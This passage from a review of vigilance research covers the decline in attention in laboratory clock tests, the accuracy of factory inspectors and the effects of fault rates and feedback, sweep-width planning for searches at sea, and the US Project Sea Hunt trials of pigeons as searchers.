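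The difference between Jerison's and Adams's results may be partly due to how long a signal lasts. Someone watching three clocks can look directly at only one, and a brief jump on another is over before they look at it. An observer with 20 seconds to find an F can look away or daydream for ten and still detect it. In Adams's task, many lapses therefore show up as slow responses rather than misses, and averaging can make them look harmless. If one response in 20 takes 15 seconds longer than it did at the start, the average rises by only 0.75 seconds, though in air defence that single delay could matter.

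Jerison's result may also be less of a decline than it sounds. Adams lists Jerison and Wallis's 1957 report on three-clock monitoring among the studies that found no decline. Dobbins (1961), in *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance*, writes that detection on complex tasks reaches a low level almost immediately and then changes little. That description fits both a very fast decline and a task that is too hard from the start. Telling the two apart depends on the first few signals, which are too few to settle much.

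Adams was too confident in concluding that the decline was "no serious threat to most man-machine systems" with complex displays and lasting signals. In later experiments with a grid of computer-generated symbols, responses slowed over 100 minutes, especially when the grid was crowded and signals were rare. The National Academies also report work from 1987 in which extra mental demands helped only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returned.

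### Teichner's pooled curve

By 1972 there were enough experiments to ask how large the decline usually was. Teichner collected 37 studies from 1950 to 1971 that used simple visual signals and reported the percentage detected. The results looked almost random when plotted together against time, and sorting them by signal rate, event rate or signal duration produced no consistent pattern.

Teichner found a pattern only when he grouped the studies by how well observers did at the start. Few experimenters had measured this, so he took the highest score from the first 30 minutes of each study and sorted the studies into bands ten percentage points wide. He drew a curve through each band by eye, then smoothed the curves, assuming they all had the same shape. The average loss was ten percentage points. Half of it came within 15 minutes, nearly all within 35, and the rest by the end of an hour.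 The National Academies give a similar account of the timing, but they cite a later paper by Teichner, so this is not independent confirmation.

The figure of ten points is rough. Taking the highest early score as the baseline exaggerates the loss, because the highest of several scores is partly due to luck. But detection may already have fallen before an experimenter took the first score, which would hide part of the loss. The smoothing also affects the figure. Before smoothing, the largest fall in any band was a little over 20 points.

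Losses on steady displays, such as a lamp that occasionally lights, generally stayed close to the average curve. Every study with an unusually large and lasting loss used a display that kept the eyes moving or adapting, such as a rotating hand, a swinging pointer or a flashing light. Teichner left continuously sweeping clock hands out of the main curves because they usually produced far greater losses than even these displays. He attributed the extra loss to visual fatigue and regarded the smaller loss on steady displays as the purer measure of failing attention. Baker's clock results cast some doubt on this explanation, because his observers had to follow the same moving hand whether its pauses were short or long, but the very large losses came only with short pauses. Brief signals may contribute as much to the loss as visual fatigue does.

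### How general the decline looked

Teichner thought the decline was "more presumed than established", though his own curves showed one on average. About half of his studies had losses below ten percentage points, and the lowest band, studies that started with 30–39% detection, showed no decline. He found only two acceptable sets of data from simulated radar, the job that had prompted the research, and neither showed a decline. One of them started in that lowest band, so detection had little room to fall. Nearly all the laboratory observers were beginners who worked for one or two sessions, while a radar operator gets months of practice.

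The decline varied as much between people as between tasks. Dobbins cites a 1959 report in which 20 to 50% of an experimental group showed no decline, although the group as a whole did. These differences were not just chance. When another experiment retested people over four weeks, their scores on visual tasks correlated at 0.82 to 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. But those scores were a poor guide to how well people did on listening tasks. An employer could therefore use a test to pick good observers for a similar job, but might have to test them again before moving them from a visual job to a listening one.

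## Studies of factory inspectors from 1932 to today

Research on factory inspectors is older than the clock test. Stanley Wyatt and J. N. Langdon wrote *Inspection processes in industry* (1932), the report that Norman Mackworth cited. It was a 60-page preliminary study for the Industrial Health Research Board, part of Britain's Medical Research Council. The board was formerly called the Industrial Fatigue Research Board, and official interest in tired workers went back to the First World War. According to *Manual Work, Technology, and Industrial Health, 1918-39*, munitions workers in 1914 and 1915 commonly worked 75 to 85 hours a week, and their output fell as fatigue accumulated.

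Fatigue from long working weeks is different from the vigilance decrement, and an inspector's output is a poor measure of how well they detect faults. In Wyatt's other studies of repetitive factory work, people tended to be slowest in the middle of a spell and to speed up towards the end. An inspector who follows this pattern may check more parts late in the spell but miss more faults.

Researchers can tell whether detection has fallen only by counting the faults an inspector missed, but in a working factory nobody knows how many faulty parts went by. They therefore either prepare batches with a known number of faults or have a second person re-examine a sample of the parts the inspector passed and rejected.

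### What an inspector does

*Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) divides inspection into four steps. The inspector examines the item, decides whether it has a fault, works out what kind of fault it is, and acts, for instance by rejecting the item or sending it back for repair. Factory inspection is far more varied than the clock test, which has one signal and one response, and it does not always depend on sight. Some inspectors listened to vacuum cleaners for mechanical faults, and others rolled needles under their palms to feel whether they were straight.

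Most inspectors have to search a part by looking at several points on its surface, because they are less likely to notice a fault the farther it is from where they are looking. A regular pattern of looks would cover the surface fastest, but Bloomfield found in 1970 that even well-practised people searched in a way that fitted a random pattern better. A random search returns to some places before it has reached others, so an inspector who runs out of time can miss an obvious fault because they never looked at it.

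*Quality control in the optical industry* (Rebsamen, Boucheix and Fayol, 2010) describes the work in a factory that made lenses for glasses. Inspectors held each lens in front of a fluorescent tube and had about five seconds to judge it. Most faults measured a few tenths of a millimetre, and specks of dust looked like faults. Whether a fault mattered depended on its size and which of the lens's three rings it was in. Inspectors allowed the most faults in the outermost ring because an optician would later cut the lens to shape. Standards were stricter for some types of lens than for others.

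Faults were common in this factory, and inspectors spent part of their time taking apart and reassembling the moulds that held the lenses rather than looking for faults. Both should make attention less likely to decline than on the clock test. Beginners mainly complained that they had too little time and did not know whether their decisions were right. Experienced inspectors said they did not need to search at all because a fault "sticks out a mile".

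### Speed and pace

Colin Drury, an American specialist in inspection, compared seven studies in *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973). The products included coins, glass bottles, food and sheet glass. With more time for each item, inspectors rejected more of the faulty items but also more of the good ones.

Drury explained this by treating inspection as a search followed by a decision. The inspector searches until something looks like a fault or time runs out. If time runs out, the item passes. Inspectors with less time therefore reject fewer good items, since they have less chance to find a harmless mark and mistake it for a fault. Drury and others later fitted this model to 11 sets of data, including some from airport baggage screening. In all but one case, the model's predictions correlated with the actual hit and false alarm rates at more than 0.8.

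Drury's result makes signal detection theory harder to apply in factories, because lack of time lowers both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, just as greater caution about rejecting items does. A hurried inspector can therefore seem to have become more cautious, even though the inspector would still reject the same marks after seeing them.

Control over the pace matters too. Sury found in 1964 that a machine-set pace could make people perform worse even when it matched the average speed they had chosen for themselves. R. Conrad's work on letter sorting, described in the MRC's *Progress Report 1954-1960*, offers a likely reason. People take longer over some items than others, so if a machine allows the same time for each, they waste time on the quick ones and fail to finish the slow ones. Tiredness makes these times more uneven, even when the average hardly changes. Late in a shift, an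 inspector at a moving belt may therefore miss faults that a self-paced inspector would catch by taking a few more seconds.

### How many faults inspectors find

Inspectors miss many faults even when their attention has not declined. Judi See, a human factors researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reviewed inspection research from the 1950s onwards. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) reports that error rates of 20 to 30% are common and that misses are more frequent than wrong rejections. No fault was found by every inspector, and the same inspector could find a fault on one occasion and miss it on another.

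The range around this average is wide. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) gives a minimum error rate of about one in 1,000, but this applies mainly to very simple accept-or-reject tasks. At the other extreme, inspectors using liquid penetrant testing, in which a liquid makes surface cracks visible, found only about half of the defects in some studies.

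Inspecting everything twice helps less than the first inspection's success rate would suggest. Belbin reported in 1957 that a first inspection of ball bearings found 63% of the faulty ones and a second found another 16%. If every fault had been equally easy to find, the second inspection would have caught 63% of the remaining 37%, or about 23% of all the faulty bearings. The faults missed the first time were presumably harder to see. Different inspectors can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. When ten people independently inspected an electronic module, their combined detection of critical faults kept improving up to the sixth inspector.

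Some errors have nothing to do with eyesight or attention. In 1969 Drury and Sheehan gave prepared batches of steel hooks to inspectors whom their company considered equally competent. One rejected many good hooks for a surface blemish she should have ignored. As a group, the inspectors wrongly rejected few hooks but missed many faulty ones, even though misses were the expensive error in that factory. Elsewhere, two groups who inspected tiny electronic components disagreed about how many were faulty. Their microscopes had the same magnification but resolved different amounts of fine detail.

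See's own experiment, reported in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), produced the opposite balance of errors from the hook inspections. In it, 82 working inspectors from American nuclear weapons plants each checked 140 parts for eight kinds of fault, taking about a minute a part. They rejected 85% of the faulty parts but also 35% of the good ones. These group figures give a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.3, so the inspectors had trouble telling good parts from bad and leaned towards rejection. If 2% of parts on a production line were faulty and inspectors performed at these rates, about 95% of the parts they rejected would be sound.

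The hit rate of 85% was only slightly above the industry average, which See gives as 80%. To improve accuracy, See tried giving a second inspector the parts that the first had been unsure about. Early results suggested that this might help, but the final analysis showed that it was neither effective nor efficient. One possible reason is that inspectors are often confident about parts they get wrong, so those parts never reach the second inspector.

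### When faults are rare

Inspectors also catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare. In a simulated inspection in 1968, Harris randomly assigned 80 inspectors to batches in which 0.25%, 1%, 4% or 16% of the items were faulty. *Effects of a Varying Environment on the Performance of an Inspection Task* (Gurley, 1971) reports that the inspectors did not know how many faults to expect, could ask about doubtful items and had no time limit. They found a slightly smaller share of the faults at 1% than at 16%, and a much smaller share at 0.25%.

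The percentage of false reports rose more and more steeply as faults became rarer. This looks surprising, because people usually become more reluctant to report a signal when signals are rare. But if the figure is the percentage of reports that were false, rather than the percentage of good items that inspectors rejected, it would rise by arithmetic alone. Suppose inspectors always catch 80% of the faulty items and wrongly reject 1% of the good ones. In batches of 10,000 items, the results would be:

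| Share of items that are faulty | Faulty items rejected | Good items rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1,280 | 84 | 6% |
| 4% | 320 | 96 | 23% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 0.25% | 20 | 100 | 83% |

In 1975 Baker and Schuck calculated d′ from Harris's data and found no reliable difference between the four groups. On their analysis, the inspectors could tell good items from bad equally well at every fault rate but were less willing to reject an item when faults were rare. Embrey points out that they did not check whether the two curves had the same spread, which the calculation assumes. Whether or not their analysis holds, more faulty items would have reached the customer.

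In 1969, Fox and Haslegrave also tested whether inspectors miss more faults when faults are rare, this time in a working factory. Inspectors checked screws for a variety of faults, either at a fixed station or on a moving belt. At the fixed station, detection rose linearly with the share of faulty screws. On the belt, which moved at 52 feet a minute, the share made no reliable difference. Embrey suspects that the belt's speed outweighed everything else. A simulated inspection of ball bearings contradicts this explanation, because the share of faulty items mattered only at a very fast pace of 240 a minute. Rare faults therefore do reduce detection in some inspection jobs, but the effect is hard to predict for a particular line.

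None of these comparisons measures a vigilance decrement. Gurley infers from Harris's experiment that detection declined less when faults were common, although he notes that Harris's account did not mention time.

### Feedback in a glassworks

The fullest study of a working inspection line is Drury and Addison's from 1973. Inspectors in a glassworks examined every unit of an expensive product, which Embrey identifies as colour television tubes. Special examiners then checked samples of the passed and rejected units. Partway through the study, the factory moved the examiners close to the inspection line, so the inspectors learned the examiners' findings much sooner. Drury and Addison compared the 12 weeks up to and including the change with the 11 weeks after it.

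Nobody knew in advance which tubes were faulty, so the two men had to work out the hit rate and false alarm rate from the samples. Let A be the share of tubes that inspectors accepted and R the share they rejected. Let x be the share of rejected tubes that were actually good, and y the share of accepted tubes that were actually faulty. Then:

hit rate = R(1 − x) / [R(1 − x) + Ay]

false alarm rate = Rx / [Rx + A(1 − y)]

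Suppose inspectors accept 900 of 1,000 tubes, and the examiners estimate from samples that 2% of the accepted tubes are faulty and 20% of the rejected ones are good. By these estimates, the inspectors caught 80 faulty tubes and missed 18, a hit rate of 82%. They also rejected 20 of the 902 good tubes, a false alarm rate of about 2%.

After the change, d′ rose reliably. The inspectors also began to adjust their caution to the share of faulty tubes, which they had not done consistently before. Quick feedback may have taught them which faults mattered and how common faults were that week. But the examiners supplied both the feedback and the measure of accuracy, so d′ would have risen if inspectors had only learned to share the examiners' opinions, even mistaken ones. Embrey also thinks the examiners' standards probably shifted with customers' demands. The study had no comparison group.

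A later experiment by Zunzanyika and Drury included a comparison group, which improved through practice alone. Other inspectors got feedback, learned beforehand which type of fault to expect, or both. The differences between these groups were no larger than the comparison group's improvement. This makes the gain in the glassworks less certain, though a few experimental sessions are a weaker test than 11 weeks on the job.

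The glassworks results also show how social pressure can affect decisions. Managers judged the inspectors partly by the share of faulty tubes that got through, and the inspectors seem to have changed their standards to keep that share constant. When the incoming glass was bad, they could reject more of the doubtful tubes. A change in a factory inspector's reject rate may therefore reflect what other people want as much as what the inspector sees. Observers in the clock test, by contrast, had no customers or production managers to consider.

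Drury and Addison checked that their data fitted signal detection theory before using it. Many others did not, including Chapman and Sinclair, who calculated d′ for the inspection of food products in 1975. Each point in the glassworks data combines a whole week's work by a group of inspectors, so a fall in detection during every shift could have gone unnoticed.

### Does detection decline during a shift?

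In 1969 Smith and Lucaccini argued that nobody had demonstrated a vigilance decrement in an industrial job. They thought industrial work was complex enough to keep people alert, while laboratory observers had little reason to keep trying at a meaningless task. This distinction was easy to lose, and two years later Gurley cited a 1969 paper by the same pair to support the claim that inspectors do not maintain their efficiency in monotonous work.

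Other critics had already questioned how well the laboratory tasks represented real monitoring. Elliott wrote in 1960 that no close simulation of a radar watch had produced the decline, and that military watchkeepers were less isolated than laboratory observers. Mackworth had found a decline for dim echoes on a simulated radar display, so Elliott's claim depends on what counts as a close simulation. Kibler objected in 1965 that real signals were seldom as weak and brief as those in experiments. He added that workers usually monitored several sources for several kinds of signal and had to make harder decisions about what to do.

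Kibler's objections apply more to some inspection jobs than to others. A scratch on a part at a fixed station stays visible for as long as the inspector looks, so a short lapse may do no harm. On a fast belt the same scratch passes out of view in a few seconds, so it is more like the double jump in Mackworth's clock test.

In 1971, Belt had the same people do a laboratory vigilance task and a realistic simulation of industrial inspection. Their detection declined during the vigilance task but stayed constant during the inspection. Belt concluded from their comments that they had been more motivated during the inspection. This is the best experimental support for Smith and Lucaccini, but the tasks differed in other ways too, so the comments are not enough to establish that motivation caused the difference in detection.

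Motivation matters in some monitoring tasks. In a 1953 experiment by D. C. Fraser, people searched a roll of film for a few holes slightly larger than the rest. They missed 39 in total when the experimenter was out of the room and 16 when he was there. Factory inspectors usually have other people around them. But the wartime radar watches suggest that motivation is only part of the explanation.

Other simulations did produce a decline. In *A Behavioral Analysis of an Assembly Line Inspection Task* (1969), Badalamente and Ayoub extended James Holland's idea that finding a signal rewards the observer for looking. A rotating disk carried imitation printed circuits past the inspector, who could press a button to stop it for one second for a closer look. Frequent faults kept inspectors pressing the button and prevented a decline in detection. Variable intervals between faults also worked better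 than fixed ones.

The benefit of variable intervals seems to conflict with C. H. Baker's finding that regular signals prevented a decline. Holland's experiments suggest an explanation. When faults come at fixed intervals, an inspector who has just found one has little reason to look closely until the next is due. This saves effort if the inspector judges the interval well, but leads to misses otherwise. However, like presses of Holland's key, the number of button presses is only a rough measure of attention, because people can examine a circuit without stopping the disk.

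In 1973 Schlegel and colleagues ran a 45-minute simulation in which inspectors watched a conveyor for rings with a particular kind of gap. Two inspectors together found more of the faulty items than one, with no reliable increase in false alarms. Their detection also declined less, even though screens stopped them from watching each other. Embrey suggests that competition kept them alert. The rings were easier to judge than most factory products, so detection can decline even when faults are not difficult to find.

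W. P. Colquhoun found in 1959 that a short rest pause improved performance on another task resembling inspection, according to the MRC. This fits Mackworth's finding on the clock that the decline wears off with rest. Other ways of interrupting the monotony may not help. Gurley had 16 people inspect circuits for an hour, at five seconds per circuit, and changed the colour of the lighting for half of them. That half did much worse on average than those who worked in white light, although the difference was not statistically reliable.

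These experiments show that attention can decline during an inspection task, particularly when faults are rare and the task is simple. But they were all simulations, so they don't refute Smith and Lucaccini's claim about industry. The main studies in working factories compared speeds, fault rates, or weeks with and without feedback, so they can't show whether inspectors found a smaller share of faults after an hour than in the first ten minutes.

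CIRCADIAN, a consultancy that advises companies on fatigue, analysed three and a half months of grille inspections at a working factory by hour of the shift, but its figures are weak evidence. In the last hour of the shift, inspectors on the production line worked fastest and rejected the lowest percentage of grilles. Neither pattern appeared when inspectors rechecked old production runs, so time of day alone is unlikely to be the cause.

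The low reject rate might mean that tired inspectors missed more faults. It might equally mean that they hurried to finish, since Drury's comparison shows that people reject fewer items when they have less time for each. Better grilles in the last hour would also have lowered the rate. To test these explanations, a factory would have to mix parts with known faults into the line throughout the shift and keep the line speed constant.

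### The replies to the critics

In a 2014 review of vigilance research for sentry duty, See defends the laboratory findings and cites Drury and Wang, who concluded in 1986 that research on inspection applies well to real industrial work. But Drury and Wang were referring to the effects of fault rates, fault types and product complexity. Those effects can occur in a factory even if attention does not decline over time there.

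See describes several realistic studies from other kinds of monitoring as well, and concludes that complex displays have not produced results significantly different from those of traditional ones. That conclusion is too strong, given a 1995 study of North American air defence in which researchers added simulated aircraft to operators' live displays. Detection showed no overall decline and fell only among operators on the midnight shift. This result supports the critics at least as much as See, because it suggests that an ordinary daytime watch on a real system may not produce a decline, while a night watch does.

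In a 2011 study, 42 working security-camera operators watched 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants. About 23% lost concentration in the first half hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. The operators were experienced and the scenes were realistic, so the study is good evidence that attention drifts in such work. But an operator who loses concentration may still notice an incident, especially if it lasts until their attention returns.

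In a third study, thirty ship's officers worked four-hour watches in a realistic simulator of a ship's bridge and took a separate vigilance test before and after each watch. They responded more slowly and had more lapses on the test after the watch. The test didn't measure whether they missed other ships, so the result shows that four hours on duty made them less alert, but not how much worse they became at the job itself.

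This evidence still best fits Embrey's 1976 view that the laboratory findings would apply most closely to long inspections with rare, simple faults and little else to keep a person alert. Few inspection jobs have all these features. An inspector who handles parts, sets the pace and finds a fault every few minutes should be less likely to lose attention than someone who silently watches a belt of nearly perfect products.

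Factories have had to choose limits without clear evidence. See and colleagues repeat a recommendation that continuous visual inspection should last no more than two hours. If the laboratory decline does occur on the line, that limit is much too long to prevent it, because most of the loss would come in the first 35 minutes. Inspectors at a Kansas City plant that See visited took working breaks, in which they changed to another duty, to avoid the problem. Such breaks cost little and may be sensible even where nobody has measured a decline.

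### Inspectors and machine inspection

In 1973 Fox estimated that 90% of inspection in the United Kingdom depended on unaided people. Machines have since taken over much of the simple measuring in mass production, where they are faster and more accurate. Inspection for surface faults was harder to automate. In 1983 Drury and Sinclair tested an automatic system on jet-engine roller bearings and found that neither the machine nor unaided inspectors performed well. Ten years later, Hou, Lin and Drury found that combinations of people, sensors and computers typically performed better than any of them alone.

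The most promising way to divide inspection between people and machines follows Drury's two steps, searching and deciding. People tend to do worse at searching than at deciding, so a machine can find suspicious places and leave an inspector to judge them. By 2017, optical inspection machines had improved inspection of flat components and surfaces at the Kansas City plant, but engineers there did not yet trust them with three-dimensional parts. See and colleagues also suggest guiding inspectors through the search with augmented reality, which adds computer-generated images to what a person sees.

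Inspectors have less to do when a machine both finds and rejects the faulty parts. They may only make sure that it is running and check a few of its decisions. See and colleagues warn that this could worsen vigilance problems. Inspectors no longer handle the parts and decide which to reject, which may protect them from a decline in attention, and they must instead watch for an occasional failure of the machine.

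Better manufacturing also makes faults rarer. Some modern production lines have as few as one faulty item in a million. An inspector who judged 12 parts a minute would see a faulty one about once in 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. Drury considers human detection ineffective at such rates. Engineers instead measure the production process and look for drift in the average measurement, which can warn them of an increase in faults before anyone has found one.

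## Searching for survivors at sea, by aircrews and by pigeons

A factory inspector knows that a faulty part will turn up sooner or later, but the crew of a search aircraft may fly all day over water with nobody in it. If the crew see nobody, either the survivors were somewhere else or the crew missed them. To judge which is more likely, whoever plans the next day's search needs to know how often crews miss survivors who are in the area they search.

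### Why crews miss a raft

Survivors look very small from the air. A person floating in an inflated life jacket shows about as much colour as a ball 37 centimetres across. From a kilometre away, that ball looks about one twenty-fourth as wide as the full moon, which is close to the finest detail normal eyesight can make out. A two-metre raft looks equally small from just over five kilometres.

The crew also have little time. A helicopter at 75 knots covers 700 metres in 18 seconds. The eye sees sharply only in a patch about two degrees wide, so an observer would need some 90 glances to cover the view from one side of the aircraft to the other, which takes half a minute at about three glances a second. People can notice a bright object outside the sharp patch, but their chances drop the further the object is from it, as they do for inspectors looking for a scratch.

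Sun glare, a restricted view, other duties and a gradual loss of concentration all make it harder for aircrews to search the sea, according to *Project Sea Hunt* (Simmons, 1981), a report on an American attempt to use pigeons as searchers. The project's first report (Simmons, 1979) reprints letters from pilots who took part. Marine Corps pilots wrote that they kept shifting their eyes between the instruments, other aircraft and the water, which left gaps in the area they had searched. J. E. Foels, acting commander of a Coast Guard air station in Hawaii, added that most small boats are white or some shade of blue and blend in with the whitecaps.

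Of all these causes, only the loss of concentration is a vigilance decrement.

### Sweep width

During the Second World War, the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out for the US Navy how to plan searches at sea. His theory starts from the fact that a crew's chance of detecting an object depends on how far to one side of the aircraft the object is when they pass it.

Suppose a crew detect 80% of the rafts they pass within a quarter of a nautical mile on either side, 40% of those between a quarter and three-quarters of a mile away, and none beyond that. The sweep width, W, adds up these chances across the whole strip of sea:

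W = ∫ p(x) dx

Here p(x) is the chance of detecting a raft at a sideways distance x. The inner band is half a mile wide in total and the two outer bands add up to one mile, so W is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.8 miles. This crew would find as many rafts as an imaginary crew who saw every raft within 0.4 miles on either side and none further out. The real crew miss as many rafts inside that strip as they find outside it.

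In two hours at 75 knots, the crew fly 150 miles and sweep 0.8 × 150 = 120 square miles. If the search area is also 120 square miles, the coverage (the area swept divided by the search area) is 1. They may still miss the raft, because they don't see everything near their track, and because wind and navigation errors make some tracks overlap and leave gaps between others.

Koopman made the cautious assumption that the track wanders over the area at random. Let L be the length of the track and A the size of the area. Each short piece of track, of length ΔL, has a chance of WΔL/A of detecting the raft and a chance of 1 − WΔL/A of missing it. Multiplying the chances of a miss over all the pieces gives e^(−WL/A), so:

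probability of detection = 1 − e^(−WL/A)

At a coverage of 1, a search has a 63% chance of finding the raft if it is in the area. If the planner initially put the chance that the raft was there at 50%, a search that finds nothing lowers it to 27%. The planner might then reasonably send the next flight elsewhere.

### Allowing for tired crews

That calculation treats the sweep width as constant for the whole flight. The sweep-width tables in American search manuals already assume ordinary fatigue, and planners reduce the width by a further 10% if crews report that they were excessively tired.

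The allowance is for general tiredness, and it doesn't depend on how long an observer has gone without a break. A well-rested observer could begin to miss more targets within half an hour and still have no fatigue to report. Suppose the crew above's detection rate falls by ten percentage points after the first half hour, the average loss that Teichner found in laboratory studies. They would then detect 70% of rafts in the inner band and 30% in the outer bands, and the sweep width would drop from 0.8 to 0.65 miles.

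| Sweep width over the two hours | Coverage | Probability of detection | Chance that the raft is in the area after a search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 miles throughout | 1.00 | 63% | 27% |
| 0.72 miles throughout (10% taken off for fatigue) | 0.90 | 59% | 29% |
| 0.8 miles for half an hour, then 0.65 | 0.86 | 58% | 30% |

On these figures, the decline reduces the search's effectiveness slightly more than the allowance for an exhausted crew does. Neither has a large effect on a single flight. But if the planner ignores the decline, each flight that finds nothing will make the planner too confident that the area is empty.

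Changing observers regularly might prevent the decline in attention altogether, as it did on Mackworth's clock test, but a small helicopter has no spare observer to take over. The Coast Guard helicopters in the pigeon tests carried two pilots and one crewman, and all three were already searching.

Trials at sea, in which an aircraft flies past targets whose positions the experimenters know, can test whether aircrews lose ten points. The Coast Guard's Research and Development Center in Connecticut ran such trials, including one in 1982 that compared human lookouts with pigeons.

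### Pigeons as factory inspectors

Psychologists had already tried pigeons as inspectors. Their method came from B. F. Skinner, who trained animals by keeping them slightly hungry and giving them food for the right response. During the Second World War he taught pigeons to steer a missile by pecking at an image of its target. The missile was to carry three birds, so that two could override one that made a mistake, but the armed forces never used it.

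Thom Verhave worked for a drug company that made about 20 million gelatin capsules a day, and he thought pigeons could pick out the faulty ones. Electronics World's *Animal Guidance Systems* (1971) describes his arrangement. A belt carried capsules past a window, and the bird pecked at the window to report a fault. The bird earned food by making the right number of pecks. After a miss or a false alarm, it got no food and its box went dark for 30 seconds.

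Verhave's results were excellent, according to Electronics World. A later account, *Cotton in the Bottle*, adds that the birds learned the job within a week and made almost no errors when two worked together. Neither source gives error rates. About one capsule in ten on the belt was faulty, which made the task easier because a bird had frequent chances to earn food. People also tend to do well when signals are that common, so the experiment is poor evidence of how pigeons would cope with a long watch for something rare.

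Rewarding the birds would also have been harder on a working production line than in the training box, because they could get food for correct reports only if someone already knew which capsules were faulty. A factory would have had to mix in known faults and reward the birds for reporting them, much as experimenters planted signals for human observers.

The company never reached that stage. Its managers were impressed, but the owners feared how competitors and the public would react to pigeons checking medicine. Verhave offered to use hawks instead, so that the company could mention the eye of a hawk in its advertising.

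W. W. Cumming trained pigeons to inspect electronic parts, but his scheme did not lead to regular use either. In *Project SEA HUNT*, a Coast Guard magazine article from about 1980, Minter attributes the general reluctance to use pigeons to "a psychological block" and imagines a bottle of vitamins marked "Inspected by Pigeon 14". Cumming's pigeons inspected diodes rather than medicine, so squeamishness can't fully explain his case, but any manufacturer would have had to explain the use of pigeons to its customers and staff.

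### The Sea Hunt birds and their training

Project Sea Hunt grew out of a two-day workshop that the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a US Navy laboratory, held in 1976. The idea was to hang three pigeons beneath a helicopter and have them report anything orange, the usual colour of rescue equipment. Simmons, who directed the project in Hawaii, said pigeons were chosen mainly for their eyesight. A pigeon sees much more of its surroundings sharply at once than a person does, so it needs fewer glances to cover the same stretch of sea.

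The birds sat in a clear chamber fixed to the helicopter's underside. Each faced a different way and had its own compartment with a padded couch, a key to peck and a feeder. Each bird could see about 200 degrees of the horizon, so neighbouring birds' views overlapped. If only one bird pecked, the object was probably where only that bird could see, and if two pecked, it was where their views overlapped. Three birds could therefore indicate six directions. A trainer in the cabin watched the signals and told the pilots the direction.

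The first four birds learned the task on the shore of Kaneohe Bay in Hawaii, and the project began training a second group in the same way in April 1979. The trainers kept the birds at about 80% of the weight they would reach eating freely. The birds first got used to the harness and the box, then learned to peck the key for food. Next, an orange plate appeared outside the window, and pecking brought food only while it was there. If a bird pecked when the plate was absent, it had to wait longer for the plate to appear.

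The trainers then made the job more like a real search. They moved the plate to a raft in the bay, eventually more than 650 metres away, played helicopter noise at over 100 decibels, and showed the plate less and less often. To pass, a bird had to work for more than two hours, with an average of over 16 minutes between targets and some gaps of more than 75 minutes. It had to respond to more than 90% of the targets within ten seconds and average less than one false alarm an hour.

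Long gaps between targets mattered in training because a learned response fades when it is no longer rewarded. Mackworth had blamed this process, called extinction, for the decline in people's attention. A pigeon that has learned to expect an orange plate every few minutes may stop looking over an empty sea. Gradually lengthening the gaps teaches it to keep looking without food. This training probably explains much of the birds' persistence, and it also gave them far more preparation than any of the human observers in the laboratory studies, most of whom had one or two sessions.

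Only three of the eight pigeons in the second group became searchers, after an average of 119 sessions and 169 hours of training each. Another learned the task well on the ground but would not peck the key in the helicopter chamber.

### The flight tests of 1978

Marine Corps and Coast Guard crews flew 22 test flights off Oahu from July to September 1978. They dropped an orange fishing float 37 centimetres across, noted its position, flew further out to sea and turned back towards it. The helicopter flew at about 140 metres and 75 knots. Everyone aboard except the trainer searched for the float and called out when they saw it, while the trainer watched for the pigeons' pecks. If the crew didn't see the float on the first pass, they circled until they did.

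Simmons analysed 89 of the 97 approaches, leaving out those with incomplete records, broken equipment or stray orange objects. The pigeons detected the float on the first pass in 80 of them, or 90%, and the crews in 34, or 38%. In those 80 approaches, the pigeons saw the float first 67 times, the crew saw it first 12 times, and both saw it at the same time once. The pigeons needed an average of 1.0 to 1.2 passes to find the float, whether the sea was calm or choppy, while the crews needed about two.

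The birds helped with some of the crews' 34 detections, because the trainer told the crew where to look when a pigeon reported the float first. The crews saw the float before the birds, or at the same time, on 13 occasions. The birds missed it nine times, and even if the crews saw it every one of those times, at least 12 of their detections came after the birds had shown them the direction. The crews would have found some of those floats anyway, but how many is unknown. The 38% is therefore probably too high as a measure of what the crews could do alone.

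The crews also had the advantage of having dropped the float themselves a few minutes earlier. They knew roughly where it was and could rest their eyes on the way out and back. Each flight lasted one or two hours and included four to six approaches, which began between two and 45 minutes apart. On a real search, the crew don't know when they will pass a survivor, or whether they will pass one at all. People detect more signals when they know one is about to come, so a crew who found 38% of the floats in these tests would probably find a smaller share on a real search at the same height and speed.

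The tests measured how much the crews detected in a series of short searches, each with a clear beginning, so they did not measure a vigilance decrement. The Marine pilots were sure that eye fatigue sets in quickly. It may, but the published figures pool all the approaches regardless of time in the air, so they cannot show whether it does.

Dividing the approaches into early and late ones would not have settled the question either, because there were too few. To have a good chance of showing that a fall from 40% to 30% was not due to luck, an experimenter would need about 350 approaches early in the flights and 350 late in them. At the rate of these tests, that would take well over 150 flights.

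Simmons also gives no false alarm rate for the 1978 flights. Training had discouraged needless pecking, but the hit rate alone cannot show how well this worked in the air.

### A real search, February 1979

On 14 February 1979 the Coast Guard took the pigeons on a search for five men whose small boat, the *Sarah Jo*, had disappeared on a fishing trip off Maui. The birds spotted several objects before the crew did, including a tree stump that looked orange. Once they reported something that the crew could not find, though the helicopter circled several times. The birds may have been wrong, or the crew may have missed it.

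The next morning, about two and a half hours into the flight, the helicopter lost power and came down in the sea about two miles off the island of Hawaii. Minter writes that it had run out of fuel. The crew escaped unhurt, but the landing tore off the chamber, and the three birds were lost with it.

The search also exposed a problem with rewarding the birds. On the test flights, a person confirmed each float by eye before the bird got its food. A search crew may see nothing worth confirming for days, so the birds would go without food rewards for far longer than they had in training. A crew could drop a practice float now and then to keep them interested, but this would take time away from the search.

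### Tests with the birds' reports kept secret

The project trained new birds and tested them in August and September 1980 on flights in which the trainer did not tell the crew what the birds had reported. The targets were small floats, a life raft, and orange buoys nearly two metres across that Hawaii had anchored offshore to attract fish. The crews knew only roughly where the buoys were. In 20 approaches, the pigeons detected 85% of the targets on the first pass and the crews detected 50%.

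Much of the difference came from the small red and orange floats, of which the pigeons detected 86% and the crews 29%. Larger targets, such as big buoys, are easier to see, so the gap was smaller, with the pigeons detecting 83% and the crews 58%.

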